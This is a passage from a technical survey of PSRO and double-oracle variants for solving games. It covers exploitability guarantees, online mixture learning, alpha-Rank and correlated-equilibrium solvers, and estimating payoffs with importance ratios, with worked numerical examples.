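*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing the mixture that achieves $G_i$. Its method, Anytime Double Oracle, solves two games in each round. In one, player 1 may use only the policies in player 1's population, while player 2 may use any policy in the full game. The other reverses the roles. Each restricted player's equilibrium strategy is the least exploitable mixture of that player's population. The program then adds a best response to each mixture. "Anytime" means that the user can stop after any round and the answer will be no worse than in earlier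 rounds.

In the A, B, C game with A and B in the population, consider a mixture that plays A with probability $x$ and B otherwise. Against this mixture, B earns $x$ and C earns $5-6x$. The larger of these payoffs is smallest when they are equal, at $x = 5/7$.

| Round | Population | Double oracle's mixture | Exploitability | Anytime Double Oracle's mixture | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
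| 1 | A | A | 1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | B | 5 | A 5/7, B 2/7 | 5/7 |
| 3 | A, B, C | A 5/7, B 1/7, C 1/7 | 0 | A 5/7, B 1/7, C 1/7 | 0 |

In round 2, B and C are both best responses to Anytime Double Oracle's mixture. If the oracle returned B, which is already in the population, the run would stop with exploitability 5/7. The algorithm therefore has to add a best response from outside the population whenever one exists.

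With this rule, the run always ends at an equilibrium of the full game. Suppose neither player has a best response outside the populations. In the game that restricts player 1, player 2's equilibrium strategy $y$ consists of best responses, so it uses only policies from player 2's population. Similarly, in the other game, player 1's strategy $x$ uses only policies from player 1's population. No policy in player 1's population earns more than $G_1$ against $y$, so $x$ earns at most $G_1$. Similarly, $y$ earns at most $G_2$ against $x$. These payoffs sum to zero, so $G_1+G_2$ is at least zero, and population exploitability must be zero.

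A simpler way to avoid getting worse is to run ordinary PSRO and keep the least exploitable restricted equilibrium found so far. In the A, B, C game, this would keep A in round 2, with exploitability 1 instead of 5/7. In *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024) found that this approach did slightly worse than their own method in larger games. They also built a ten-policy game in which double oracle's exploitability rises in every round except the last.

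### Anytime PSRO

Anytime Double Oracle has to solve games in which one player can use every policy in the full game, which is impractical in large games. Anytime PSRO replaces that player with a neural network that keeps learning. For each player, a round goes as follows:

1. The program starts with an even mixture over the player's population.
2. It trains an opposing network against the mixture for a few steps.
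3. It shifts the mixture towards the policies that do well against that network.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, then adds the opposing network to the opponent's population.

Step 3 uses an algorithm that keeps regret low. Regret is how much more the best single fixed choice would have earned over time than the learner did. If the opposing network were an exact best response at every step, the average mixture would guarantee a payoff within $r$ of $G_i$, where $r$ is the average regret. If $r$ were also at most 0.01 in every round, exploitability could never rise by more than 0.01. The errors wouldn't accumulate, because exploitability would always stay within 0.01 of population exploitability, which can't rise.

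The guarantee depends on finding the best responses. Suppose the population contains A and B, but the opposing network learns only to play B. Against B, A loses and B ties, so the mixture moves to B alone, which has exploitability 5. Missing a single best response therefore brings back the jump that the method was meant to prevent.

In experiments, each round used about 800,000 training games and 20,000 updates to the mixture. McAleer and colleagues found that exploitability rose little between rounds in Leduc poker, but varied more than with ordinary PSRO in a tiny version of Battleship. They suspect the rounds were too short for the mixture to settle.

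### Adding a mixed policy

Anytime PSRO chooses a better mixture, but the policies it adds are usually deterministic, and some equilibria need a great many of those. McAleer and colleagues illustrate this with a larger version of rock-paper-scissors, in which the policies form a ring and each beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and ties with the rest. With an odd number of policies, the only equilibrium plays all of them equally often, so the population needs every one. With six policies, as in their example, an even mixture of the first, third and fifth is also an equilibrium, but a run that starts from the first policy still has to add the second and fourth on the way.

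A single policy that randomises evenly over the ring would solve the game at once. Self-Play PSRO therefore adds a randomised policy in each round, along with the usual best response. It learns this policy while Anytime PSRO's other training is going on:

1. The player's mixture includes a new, untrained policy from the start of the round.
2. The opposing network trains against the whole mixture.
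3. The new policy trains against the opposing network, using records of the same games.
4. The program adjusts the mixture's weights, including the weight on the new policy.
5. At the end, the program adds the average of the new policy's play over the round to the population.

The average is useful because the new policy and the opposing network keep adapting to each other, so in a cyclic game the new policy may pass through many strategies without settling. The average mixes those strategies. The program can play the average by saving copies of the policy during training and drawing one at random before each game.

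The extra policy needs more computation but no extra games. From the first round, Self-Play PSRO was much less exploitable than the other two methods in Leduc poker, small Battleship and four-throw rock-paper-scissors. Adding the new policy's final version instead of its average was less effective, but still beat Anytime PSRO. When McAleer and colleagues returned to the restricted equilibrium as the mixture, exploitability sometimes rose sharply, even with the extra policy.

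The new policy isn't guaranteed to be useful. A useless one can't raise population exploitability, but it makes the right mixture harder to learn because its behaviour keeps changing. For this reason, Self-Play PSRO often levelled off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO. McAleer and colleagues suggest switching to Anytime PSRO partway through a run, but have no rule for when to switch.

### Training against an opponent who can adapt

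In Efficient PSRO, Zhou and colleagues change the new policy's objective by training it in an unrestricted-restricted game, where the learner may use any policy and the opponent may use any mixture of its existing population. The opponent adjusts its mixture during training, so the learner needs a policy that does well against any mixture the opponent chooses.

With A and B in the opponent's population, the learner's exact solution is to play B with probability 6/7 and C with probability 1/7. This earns 5/7 against both A and B. Double oracle's response, C, earns 5 against B but −1 against A.

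The less robust policy, C, is the more useful addition here because it brings population exploitability to zero. Adding the more robust 6/7–1/7 mixture as a single policy only lowers it from 5/7 to 25/49, because a player who wants to use C must also use six times as much B. If the program keeps adding exact solutions of this kind, population exploitability is multiplied by 5/7 every round and never reaches zero. Range of skill, a method from 2007, also adds solutions of this kind. McAleer and colleagues note that its only known guarantee is gradual convergence, possibly over exponentially many rounds, whereas Anytime Double Oracle finishes after at most as many rounds as the game has deterministic policies.

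Zhou and colleagues prove what they call monotonic policy space expansion. Let $\pi$ and $\sigma$ be the learner's policy and the opponent's mixture at equilibrium in one round, and $\pi'$ and $\sigma'$ the same in the next. The theorem states that $u(\pi,\sigma') \le u(\pi,\sigma)$, meaning that the old policy earns no more against the opponent's new mixture than it did against the old one. The proof is a chain of three inequalities:

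$$u(\pi,\sigma') \;\le\; u(\pi',\sigma') \;\le\; u(\pi',\sigma) \;\le\; u(\pi,\sigma).$$

The first holds because $\pi'$ is a best response to $\sigma'$, and the last because $\pi$ is a best response to $\sigma$. The middle one holds because the opponent could still have played $\sigma$ but did at least as well with $\sigma'$.

The chain also shows that the learner's equilibrium payoff can't rise, which restates the earlier result about population exploitability. The theorem doesn't show that $\pi'$ is stronger than $\pi$. It also assumes exact equilibria, while the program learns approximate ones.

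In Kuhn and Leduc poker, Zhou and colleagues report that their method reached similar exploitability to other PSRO methods with less than a tenth of the games and less than a fiftieth of the running time. It needs fewer games mostly because it doesn't use a payoff table. Training 100 policies for 10,000 games each takes one million games, but filling a 100-by-100 table at 1,000 games per entry takes another ten million. Parallel training also contributed to the shorter running time.

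They also state a convergence rate that depends only on the logarithm of the population size, but the proof has an error. It uses the inequality

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sqrt{\ln i}\;\le\;\sqrt{\ln\big(k(k+1)/2\big)},$$

which fails for every $k$ from 3 upwards. At $k=3$ the left side is 1.88 and the right side is 1.34.

### Learning the mixture while the population grows

Double oracle solves each meta-game from scratch. *Online Double Oracle* (Dinh, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of the same name that instead updates one mixture continuously as the game repeats. The method needs no cooperation from the opponent and can learn to exploit a weak one. Against someone who always throws rock, for example, it would learn to throw paper, while a player at equilibrium would keep mixing rock, paper and scissors.

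It uses multiplicative weights, an algorithm that multiplies each policy's weight by $\exp(\eta u)$ after every round of play, where $u$ is what the policy would have earned and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Dividing the weights by their sum gives the next mixture. Each round, the program also looks for a best response to the opponent's average play since the last addition. If that response is new, the program adds it and makes all the weights equal again.

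With payoffs scaled to a range of 1, the average regret after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln k}{2T}},$$

where $k$ is the final population size. For $k=20$, getting this below 0.05 takes about 12,000 rounds. If both players use the method, their average strategies approach an equilibrium at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{k\ln k/T}$. The guarantee covers the full game because the program keeps checking for better responses outside the population.

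Running multiplicative weights on all $n$ policies in the full game gives a bound of $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$. This is smaller than Online Double Oracle's bound unless $n$ is greater than $k^k$, which is about $10^{26}$ for $k=20$. The main advantage of Online Double Oracle is therefore that it stores and updates only $k$ weights, although in the worst case $k$ equals $n$.

### Giving a newcomer its past

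Resetting the weights discards everything the learner knew about its old policies. In *Virtual Double Oracle*, Wang and colleagues avoid this by giving each new policy the weight it would have had if it had been in the population from the start. This requires only one calculation. A policy's average payoff against a series of opponents equals its payoff against their average mixture, so after $\tau$ rounds

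$$\sum_{t=1}^{\tau} u(s,\sigma^t) = \tau\,u(s,\bar\sigma), \qquad w(s)=\exp\big(\eta\,\tau\,u(s,\bar\sigma)\big),$$

where $s$ is the new policy, $\sigma^t$ the opponent's mixture in round $t$, $\bar\sigma$ the average of those mixtures, and $w(s)$ the new policy's weight.

Suppose an opponent has played A six times and B four times when C joins the population. C would have earned 6 × (−1) + 4 × 5 = 14 in total, which is ten times the 1.4 it earns against the average mixture. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weights are $e^{-0.4}$ for A, $e^{0.6}$ for B and $e^{1.4}$ for C. The learner therefore plays C 62% of the time, B 28% and A 10%, whereas after a reset it would play each a third of the time.

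In an example, Wang and colleagues add a new policy with weight 3 to two old policies with weights 2 and 1. The old policies' probabilities become 1/3 and 1/6, which keeps their 2:1 ratio, and the new policy's probability is 1/2. They define the cost of an insertion as the logarithm of the factor by which it increases the total weight, here $\ln(6/3) = \ln 2$.

Their theorem bounds regret in terms of these costs. If the total cost is at most $ck$ for some constant $c$, and the learning rate is $\sqrt{2ck/T}$, the average strategies have exploitability at most $\sqrt{2ck/T}$ within the discovered population. Online Double Oracle's rate has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\ln k}$, which is about 2.2 for 130 policies.

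The limit on total cost is an assumption, and a policy discovered late can have a high insertion cost. Suppose it would have earned 0.1 more per round than any old policy over 1,100 rounds. With $\eta=1/11$, its weight is then at least $e^{10}$ times that of any old policy, and if there are few old policies, its insertion cost is close to 10. In tests of up to 65,536 rounds, the highest cost per policy ranged from 0.7 to 4.0 across games. This supports the assumption, although the tests used a fixed learning rate instead of the theorem's.

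The theorem also doesn't cover policies that the program hasn't found. If both players know only A and B and always play B, exploitability within the discovered population is zero, but in the full game it is 5. Online Double Oracle's guarantee does cover undiscovered policies, though its rate is weaker.

Large weights can also make the learner commit too heavily to one policy. Discounted Virtual Double Oracle reduces this risk by dividing the exponent in $w(s)$ by a number $\beta$ each time a policy joins. With $\beta=2$, the weights 2, 1 and 3 become their square roots, and the new policy's share falls from 50% to 42%. A very large $\beta$ makes the weights almost equal, as in a reset.

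The experiments ran until each player had searched for a best response 200 times. The table shows the exploitability of the average strategies in the full game, with exact best responses and payoffs scaled so that the largest is 1. The last column gives double oracle's restricted equilibrium.

| Game | Online Double Oracle | Virtual Double Oracle | Discounted, best $\beta$ | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
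| Kuhn poker | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | about 0 |
| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.0097 | 0.0099 | 0.0048 |
| Leduc poker, eight cards | 0.0139 | 0.0078 | 0.0082 | 0.0050 |
| Four-card Goofspiel | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.009 | about 0 |
| Liar's Dice, five-sided dice | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.104 |

Virtual Double Oracle beat Online Double Oracle in five of the six games, but plain double oracle beat every online method in all six. These results therefore don't support learning the mixture gradually when a program can solve each meta-game exactly. The discounted version has an unfair advantage, because Wang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for each game after seeing the results. The best value was usually 2, but it was 50 in Goofspiel. Online Double Oracle responded to the opponent's average play over the whole run instead of since the last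 addition, so that the methods differed only in how they set the weights.

In Leduc poker, the restricted equilibrium of Virtual Double Oracle's final population had an exploitability of 0.027, almost three times that of the average strategies the method had played. The result is less extreme than the one with A and B, but it also shows that an equilibrium of the population can be a worse choice than another mixture of the same policies.

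### How many additions can it take?

Even if population exploitability never rises, it may barely fall for a very long time. In Zhang and Sandholm's number-picking game, the player who picks the higher number wins 1, or 2 if it is higher by exactly one. If the highest number in the population is $m$, then playing $m+1$ earns at least 1 against every mixture of the population. Population exploitability therefore stays at 1 or above until the population includes the highest number the game allows, and then drops to zero.

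Anytime Double Oracle has to move up one number at a time in this game, like PSRO with any other mixture. Adding only policies that improve the payoff by some minimum amount doesn't help either, since every step brings a large improvement. A less accurate oracle might do better, because it could return the top number and end the run. Against a player who always picks $m$, the top number earns 1, only one less than the best response.

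Zhang and Sandholm prove five lower bounds, each for a game with a compact description whose size depends on $k$. In each game, double oracle needs a number of rounds exponential in $k$. The games differ in how much bad luck it takes for double oracle to be this slow, and in how much a player can still gain by deviating before those rounds are over.

| Game | Bad luck required | Gain that remains |
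|---|---|---|
| Guessing a string of $k$ bits, zero-sum | none | exponentially small |
| Number picking, zero-sum | none beyond a random start | constant |
| Number picking without the bonus, zero-sum | random start and unlucky ties between best responses | constant |
| Tree-shaped game, not zero-sum | unlucky start and choice of equilibria | about $1/k$ |
| Tree-shaped game, zero-sum | unlucky start, equilibria and best responses | about $1/k$ |

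The string-guessing game is slow to solve only if the user needs an exact equilibrium. That equilibrium requires exponentially many policies, but after $2t$ rounds the players can gain only an amount proportional to $1/t$ by deviating.

In a tree-shaped game, every sequence of moves leads to a separate situation, as in poker when players remember everything they have seen. The zero-sum example of this type relies on ties. Many of player 2's policies are equally good because they differ only in situations where player 2's choice makes no difference, and with unlucky tie-breaking the oracle returns them one by one. Requiring a minimum improvement would exclude those additions, and the lower bound would no longer hold. It is unknown whether double oracle can take exponentially long in zero-sum games of this type without unlucky tie-breaking. Two variants that combine policies within the game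 tree, sequence-form and extensive-form double oracle, are guaranteed to need only polynomially many rounds in these games.

### Which guarantees survive errors?

The guarantee for population exploitability survives poor training and noisy payoffs, because it depends only on which policies are in the population. The guarantee for the chosen mixture survives in a weaker form. Suppose the mixture has average regret $r$ on the estimated payoffs, every payoff estimate is within $e$ of the truth, and the opposing network is always within $\varepsilon$ of a best response. Then the average mixture $\bar\sigma_i$ satisfies

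$$g_i(\bar\sigma_i)\;\ge\;G_i-r-2e-\varepsilon.$$

To see this, we can compare the learner with the player's least exploitable mixture, which earns at least $G_i$ against any opponent under the true payoffs, and so at least $G_i-e$ under the estimated ones. The learner's average estimated payoff is at most $r$ lower, and its average true payoff is at most another $e$ lower. A perfect opponent could have reduced the true average by a further $\varepsilon$.

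Exploitability is therefore at most $r+2e+\varepsilon$ above population exploitability. With $r=0.02$, $e=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this limit is 0.22. In a large game nobody knows $\varepsilon$, so a program can't confirm that exploitability has stayed within the limit. In the earlier example, when the network found only B, $\varepsilon$ was 5.

With learned responses, Anytime Double Oracle is no longer guaranteed to reach an exact equilibrium, because near a tie, learning may return a policy the player already has, as it could with B in round 2. Online Double Oracle can work with approximate responses, but its average regret rises by about $\varepsilon$.

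Virtual Double Oracle's theorem assumes exact payoffs. Noise matters because the formula for a newcomer's weight multiplies the payoff by $\eta\tau$ inside an exponential. With $\eta=1/11$ and 1,100 rounds of history, a payoff error of 0.05 changes the weight by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. With $\beta=50$, the same error changes it by about 11%.

Wang and colleagues tested imperfect responses by replacing each of the best response's actions with a random one 10% of the time. In Leduc poker, Virtual Double Oracle's exploitability rose to 0.031, compared with 0.022 for Online Double Oracle and 0.017 for the discounted version with $\beta=50$. Goofspiel showed the same pattern. They did not run plain double oracle with imperfect responses, so it is unclear whether it would have kept its lead.

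## What changes with more players or partly shared interests?

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can prepare a Nash equilibrium strategy alone. That strategy secures the value of the game against any opponent, including one from a different training run. This guarantee disappears when there are more than two players or when the players partly share interests.

The earlier example of two people trying to meet shows why. Each cell gives what the two of them earn.

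| | Station | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Station | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Park | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: both players go to the station, both go to the park, or each chooses the station with probability 1/3 and earns only 2/3 on average. A double oracle run that starts from the park stops there immediately, because the best response to the park is the park, and a run that starts from the station stops there for the same reason. Both runs have exploitability 0, but if player 1 from one run is paired with player 2 from the other, they go to different places and earn nothing.

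In a two-player zero-sum game, if each player takes a strategy from a different equilibrium, the two strategies also form an equilibrium, because each guarantees its player's value whatever the opponent does. With a third player, this need not hold, even if payoffs still sum to zero. Suppose two players earn money only if they choose the same meeting place, and a third player, who makes no decisions, pays whatever they earn. The game is zero-sum, but the first two players still have to coordinate, since strategies from different equilibria can send them to different places.

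Nash equilibria also become hard to compute, because linear programming no longer finds them and no efficient algorithm is known for games in general. The argument that double oracle stops at an equilibrium still works only if the solver can find an equilibrium of each meta-game. Even then, double oracle doesn't control which equilibrium it reaches.

### Swapping partners between training runs

The laser-tag experiment of Lanctot and colleagues was an early measurement of how badly agents can do with strangers. To swap partners between training runs, they paired every run's player 1 policy with every run's player 2 policy for 100 games and recorded the two players' total reward. If $\bar D$ is the average for pairs from the same run and $\bar O$ the average for pairs from different runs, the proportional loss is

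$$R_- = \frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

This effect is called joint-policy correlation. The table compares agents that learned side by side to agents trained with ten levels of Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, the parallel version of PSRO.

| Game | Side by side: same run | Different runs | Loss | Hierarchy: same run | Different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
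| Laser tag, medium map | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 27.0 | 23.5 | 13% |
| Laser tag, large map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |
| Gathering apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 0.3% | 139.7 | 138.7 | 0.7% |
| Finding a path | 108.7 | 106.3 | 2% | 90.2 | 91.5 | none |

(For the medium map, Lanctot and colleagues print losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which don't match their own average rewards.)

On the large map, the hierarchy's agents did slightly worse with familiar partners but almost three times as well with strangers. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. The loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. In the last two games, where players hardly depend on each other's habits, training against a mixture only reduced the reward.

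The measure adds both players' rewards, so a lower score in laser tag means fewer tags in total and doesn't show which player was stronger. The agents paired from separate runs were trained by the same algorithm and differed only in their random seed. Agents trained by different methods could do even worse together.

### alpha-Rank and the response it needs

One way to avoid the difficulties with Nash equilibria is to use a different solution that is unique and easier to compute. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, used alpha-Rank as the solver in PSRO. alpha-Rank uses a graph with a node for every combination of the players' policies. An arrow leads from one combination to another if one player can earn more by making that change alone. A random walk follows these arrows, with a small chance of stepping backwards, and each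 combination's weight is the share of time the walk spends there in the long run.

Nearly all the weight is on sink groups, sets of combinations that the walk can leave only by a backward step. A sink group can be a single combination or a cycle. In the meeting game, "both at the station" and "both at the park" are each a sink group. Solving a system of linear equations gives the weights, even with many players.

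In a symmetric two-player game with a shared population, the nodes are single policies and each arrow leads from the loser to the winner. The walk therefore depends on who wins, while an ordinary best response also depends on the size of the win. This mismatch can make PSRO miss the policy that alpha-Rank would choose in the full game. Here is an example from Muller and colleagues with specific numbers filled in:

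| | P | Q | R | S | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| Q | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| R | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| S | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| W | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

W beats everything, so alpha-Rank gives it all the weight in the full game. But a run that starts from R adds S, then P, then Q, and alpha-Rank then gives P, Q, R and S weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Muller and colleagues print different weights, but the conclusion is the same. Against this mixture, R earns 38.7 because of its huge win over Q, while W earns only 0.1. The oracle returns R, which is already in the population, so the run stops without W. A Nash solver would have found W, because W earns more than 0 against the restricted equilibrium and no policy in the population can.

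Muller and colleagues repair this with a preference-based best response, which maximises the total weight of the policies it beats:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_k x_k\,\mathbf{1}\big[u_1(\pi,\pi_k)>u_2(\pi,\pi_k)\big].$$

Here $x_k$ is the alpha-Rank weight of policy $\pi_k$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when $\pi$ wins and 0 otherwise. In the example, P scores 0.3, Q and R score 0.4, S scores 0.2 and W scores 1, so the oracle returns W. When each player has a separate population, the score of $\pi$ is the total weight of the combinations in which the player would get a higher payoff by switching to $\pi$. The oracle then returns one response per player for each sink group in the meta-game.

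With a shared population, this method always reaches the full game's sink group. It finds the whole group if the group is a single policy, and at least a cycle within it otherwise. With separate populations, it can stop too early. In one three-player counterexample, several players must change their policies to reach the sink, and a mediocre combination prevents this. The method can be fixed by making the oracle return a policy from outside the population whenever one has a positive score. The run then finds all of at least one sink group, though not necessarily a good one. In the meeting game, a run that starts from the park still stays there, because no player gains by leaving alone.

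In experiments on random games with up to five players and 30 policies each, the preference-based response found more of the combinations that alpha-Rank favours than an ordinary best response did. Muller and colleagues also tested alpha-Rank as a solver in poker with ordinary best responses. It did about as well as Nash in two-player Kuhn poker. In three-player Leduc poker, the players' total gain from deviating fell faster with alpha-Rank than with uniform mixing or projected replicator dynamics.

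The new response is harder to train because it should maximise how often it comes out ahead, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average payoff. The two goals coincide in a symmetric two-player game where every result is a win or a loss. In other games, the learner needs a different algorithm.

### What does a shared signal buy?

Nash equilibrium requires the players to randomise independently, while correlated equilibrium lets them use a shared signal, such as a traffic light. Suppose two drivers reach a junction. If both go, they crash and each loses 10. If only one goes, that driver earns 1 and the other earns 0. If both wait, both earn 0.

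The game has three Nash equilibria. In two, the same driver always goes first. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/11, so they both wait 83% of the time, crash 0.8% of the time and earn 0 on average. A traffic light that picks one driver at random to go first gives each an average of 1/2 with no crashes. Neither driver gains by disobeying it, since a driver with a green light would give up 1 by waiting and a driver with a red light would crash by going.

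In general, a trusted device draws a combination of policies $\pi = (\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$ with probability $\sigma(\pi)$ and tells each player only their own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by switching after hearing the recommendation. For every player $i$, recommended policy $\pi_i$ and alternative $\pi_i'$,

$$\sum_{\pi_{-i}}\sigma(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\,\big[u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\big]\;\le\;0.$$

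A coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by choosing a fixed policy before hearing the recommendation:

$$\sum_{\pi}\sigma(\pi)\,\big[u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi)\big]\;\le\;0.$$

For example, suppose a device picks rock, paper or scissors at random and shows both players the same throw to make. If they follow it, they always tie. A player who ignores the device faces a random throw and still averages 0, so the arrangement is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who sees "rock" knows that the opponent saw it too and can win with paper, so the arrangement isn't a correlated equilibrium.

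Both sets of conditions are linear in the probabilities $\sigma(\pi)$, so linear programming can find a solution, or the solution with the highest total payoff, for any number of players. However, the program has one probability for every combination of policies, so it grows as fast as the payoff table. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so the best correlated equilibrium has at least as high a total payoff as the best Nash equilibrium.

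### Joint PSRO

Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, built these solutions into Joint PSRO. The solver returns a distribution over combinations of policies instead of a separate mixture for each player. There are two versions of the response step:

- For a coarse correlated equilibrium, each player trains one response against the other players' part of the distribution. The others' policies are still drawn together, so any coordination among them remains.
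- For a correlated equilibrium, each player trains a separate response for every policy the device might recommend. The opponents' probabilities are those that apply given that recommendation.

The second version can double the population in each round, so in their experiments Marris and colleagues added only the response with the largest gain for each player.

The convergence argument resembles the one for double oracle. Each round either adds at least one new policy or finds only responses that are already in the population. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the second case must eventually occur. The solver's conditions then guarantee that none of these responses improves on following the device. Since they are the best responses in the full game, no other policy improves on it either. This argument assumes exact payoffs and responses, and the number of rounds can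 be exponential in the worst case.

At the junction, suppose both drivers start with only "wait". The best response is "go", so both populations now contain both policies. If the solver chooses the fair traffic light, a driver earns 1/2 by obeying it, 0 by always waiting and −4.5 by always going. No response improves on obeying, so the run ends.

The solver still has to choose among many equilibria. Maximising total payoff doesn't select a single one at the junction, because the fair light and both "same driver first" equilibria each have a total payoff of 1. Marris and colleagues propose the maximum Gini correlated equilibrium, which spreads probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow by maximising $1-\sum_\pi\sigma(\pi)^2$. This equilibrium always exists and is unique.

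However, spreading the probability can lower the players' payoffs. At the junction, the maximum Gini solution lets each driver go alone 32.7% of the time, makes both wait 31.3% of the time and causes a crash 3.3% of the time. Each driver's average payoff is 0, no better than without a signal. A stricter version, which makes obeying better than disobeying by the largest possible margin, selects the fair light.

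Marris and colleagues tested the coarse version with exact payoffs and responses on three games. In three-player Kuhn poker, several solvers converged almost exactly. In Trade Comm, two players each hold a secret item and send one message. They earn a point only if they then propose compatible trades. All the exact coarse correlated solvers reached the highest possible total payoff in this game, while the older PSRO solvers did not. Joint PSRO also reached the highest total in Sheriff, a bargaining game between a smuggler and an inspector.

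Part of this success may have come from how the software broke ties. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, found that the best-response program always picked the first of several equally good actions, which gave the players an accidental convention. When they made it choose randomly among tied actions, Joint PSRO still converged to an equilibrium but no longer reached the highest total in Trade Comm or Sheriff. Tie-breaking may not be the whole explanation, because their solver also allowed a small error, and an approximate solver had already fallen short in Trade Comm in the 2021 tests.

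The starting policy also matters. In the meeting game, Joint PSRO stops immediately if it starts from the park, because a signal can't recommend a policy that the population doesn't contain.

### NeuPL-JPSRO

Liu and colleagues scaled up the coarse version with NeuPL-JPSRO. Like NeuPL, it stores all policies in one neural network. The network's input includes a learned list of numbers that identifies the policy to play. But training one policy can alter another because they share the network.

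In one example, player 1 publicly picks a direction and player 2 earns a reward for picking a different one. If player 1 always goes left, player 2 learns what to do after "left" but gets no practice after "right". Later training can change what player 2 does after "right", so other policies' best responses keep changing too.

NeuPL-JPSRO prevents this in three steps:

1. At the start of each round, the program freezes a copy of the network and uses it to play all the existing policies.
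2. Each player trains a new response against the frozen policies, building on the network's existing skills.
3. Meanwhile, the shared network learns to imitate the new responses and to keep its old policies the same as in the frozen copy.

If the imitation is perfect and the payoffs and responses are exact, the method is equivalent to Joint PSRO and has the same guarantee. In practice, all three are approximate. As in NeuPL, a second network predicts the payoffs, but the solver still needs a value for every combination of policies.

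NeuPL-JPSRO approached an equilibrium about as fast as exact Joint PSRO across six small games, including three-player Kuhn poker. On Leduc poker, it was faster for the first 20 rounds. Liu and colleagues suggest that imperfect responses can help early on because they randomise more. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a policy that plays paper 80% of the time is less exploitable than one that always plays paper.

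They also tried a simulated running cheetah, with one player controlling the rear leg and the other the front leg. Both earned a reward for forward speed. The rear-leg player first learned to lift its unskilled partner out of the way, and later policies ran with both legs. After 16 rounds, the average reward was higher than with self-play and varied less between runs. A rear-leg policy trained on many partner mixtures could also test an unknown partner's ability, then either cooperate or take over. But its partners came from the same population, so this was easier than the swap test of Lanctot and colleagues.

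The largest test was a four-player, two-team game of capture the flag in which players saw only part of the map. NeuPL-JPSRO found eight successive policies, including ones that defended the home base or followed a teammate. To check for remaining weaknesses, Liu and colleagues trained six separate opponents against each round's solution. The best of the six found an improvement in each of the first five rounds but not in the sixth.

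Opponents that started from scratch stopped finding improvements after about three rounds, while those that started with parts of the trained network kept finding them. A run that relied on opponents starting from scratch would have stopped too early. The lack of improvement in round 6 is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the players had reached an equilibrium.

### What must the players share at deployment?

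| Solution | What the players need |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, two-player zero-sum | Nothing shared |
| Nash equilibrium, other games | Agreement on which equilibrium to play |
| alpha-Rank over combinations | Agreement on the distribution and a joint draw from it |
| Correlated equilibrium | Agreement on the distribution and a trusted device that sends private signals |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium | The same, plus a commitment to obey before hearing the signal |

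Even if players draw their strategies jointly from alpha-Rank's distribution, some player may not want to follow the draw, because a sink group can be a cycle in which someone always gains by switching.

In Joint PSRO, the device needs to send signals only once, before the game starts, because each signal recommends a policy for the whole game. But whoever computes the distribution it uses needs to know every player's payoffs. Marris and colleagues point out that the device also doesn't solve the problem of choosing an equilibrium, since the players must still agree on the distribution.

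Players who lose a shared signal can do worse than if they had never had one. If the traffic light fails and each driver goes with probability 1/2, they crash a quarter of the time and each loses 2.25 on average. They would have averaged 0 under the mixed Nash equilibrium, which needs no signal.

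## How can importance ratios estimate payoffs from games already played?

Games with more players have more combinations of policies to test, so a program would gain more from reusing recorded games. It can do this by using importance ratios to reweight the recorded results and estimate payoffs under different conditions.

An importance ratio is the probability of an event under the distribution of interest divided by its probability under the distribution that produced the data. Suppose C has played many games against an opponent who chose A and B equally often, and we want to know what C would earn against someone who chooses A 80% of the time. Games against A get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and games against B get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. C earns −1 against A and 5 against B, so the weighted results are −1.6 and 2. Their average is 0.2, which matches the direct calculation, 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 5.

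### When is the estimate unbiased?

Let $q$ be the distribution that produced the data, $p$ the distribution of interest and $f(x)$ the payoff when event $x$ happens. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}f(x)\right]=\sum_{x:\,q(x)>0} q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)=\sum_{x:\,q(x)>0}p(x)f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(x)].$$

The last step requires $q(x)$ to be positive wherever $p(x)f(x)$ is not zero. Textbooks usually require the data to cover every event that $p$ makes possible, but Liu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that events with a payoff of zero can be missing because they add nothing to the sum. The average of many weighted games has the same expected value as a single weighted game, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average.

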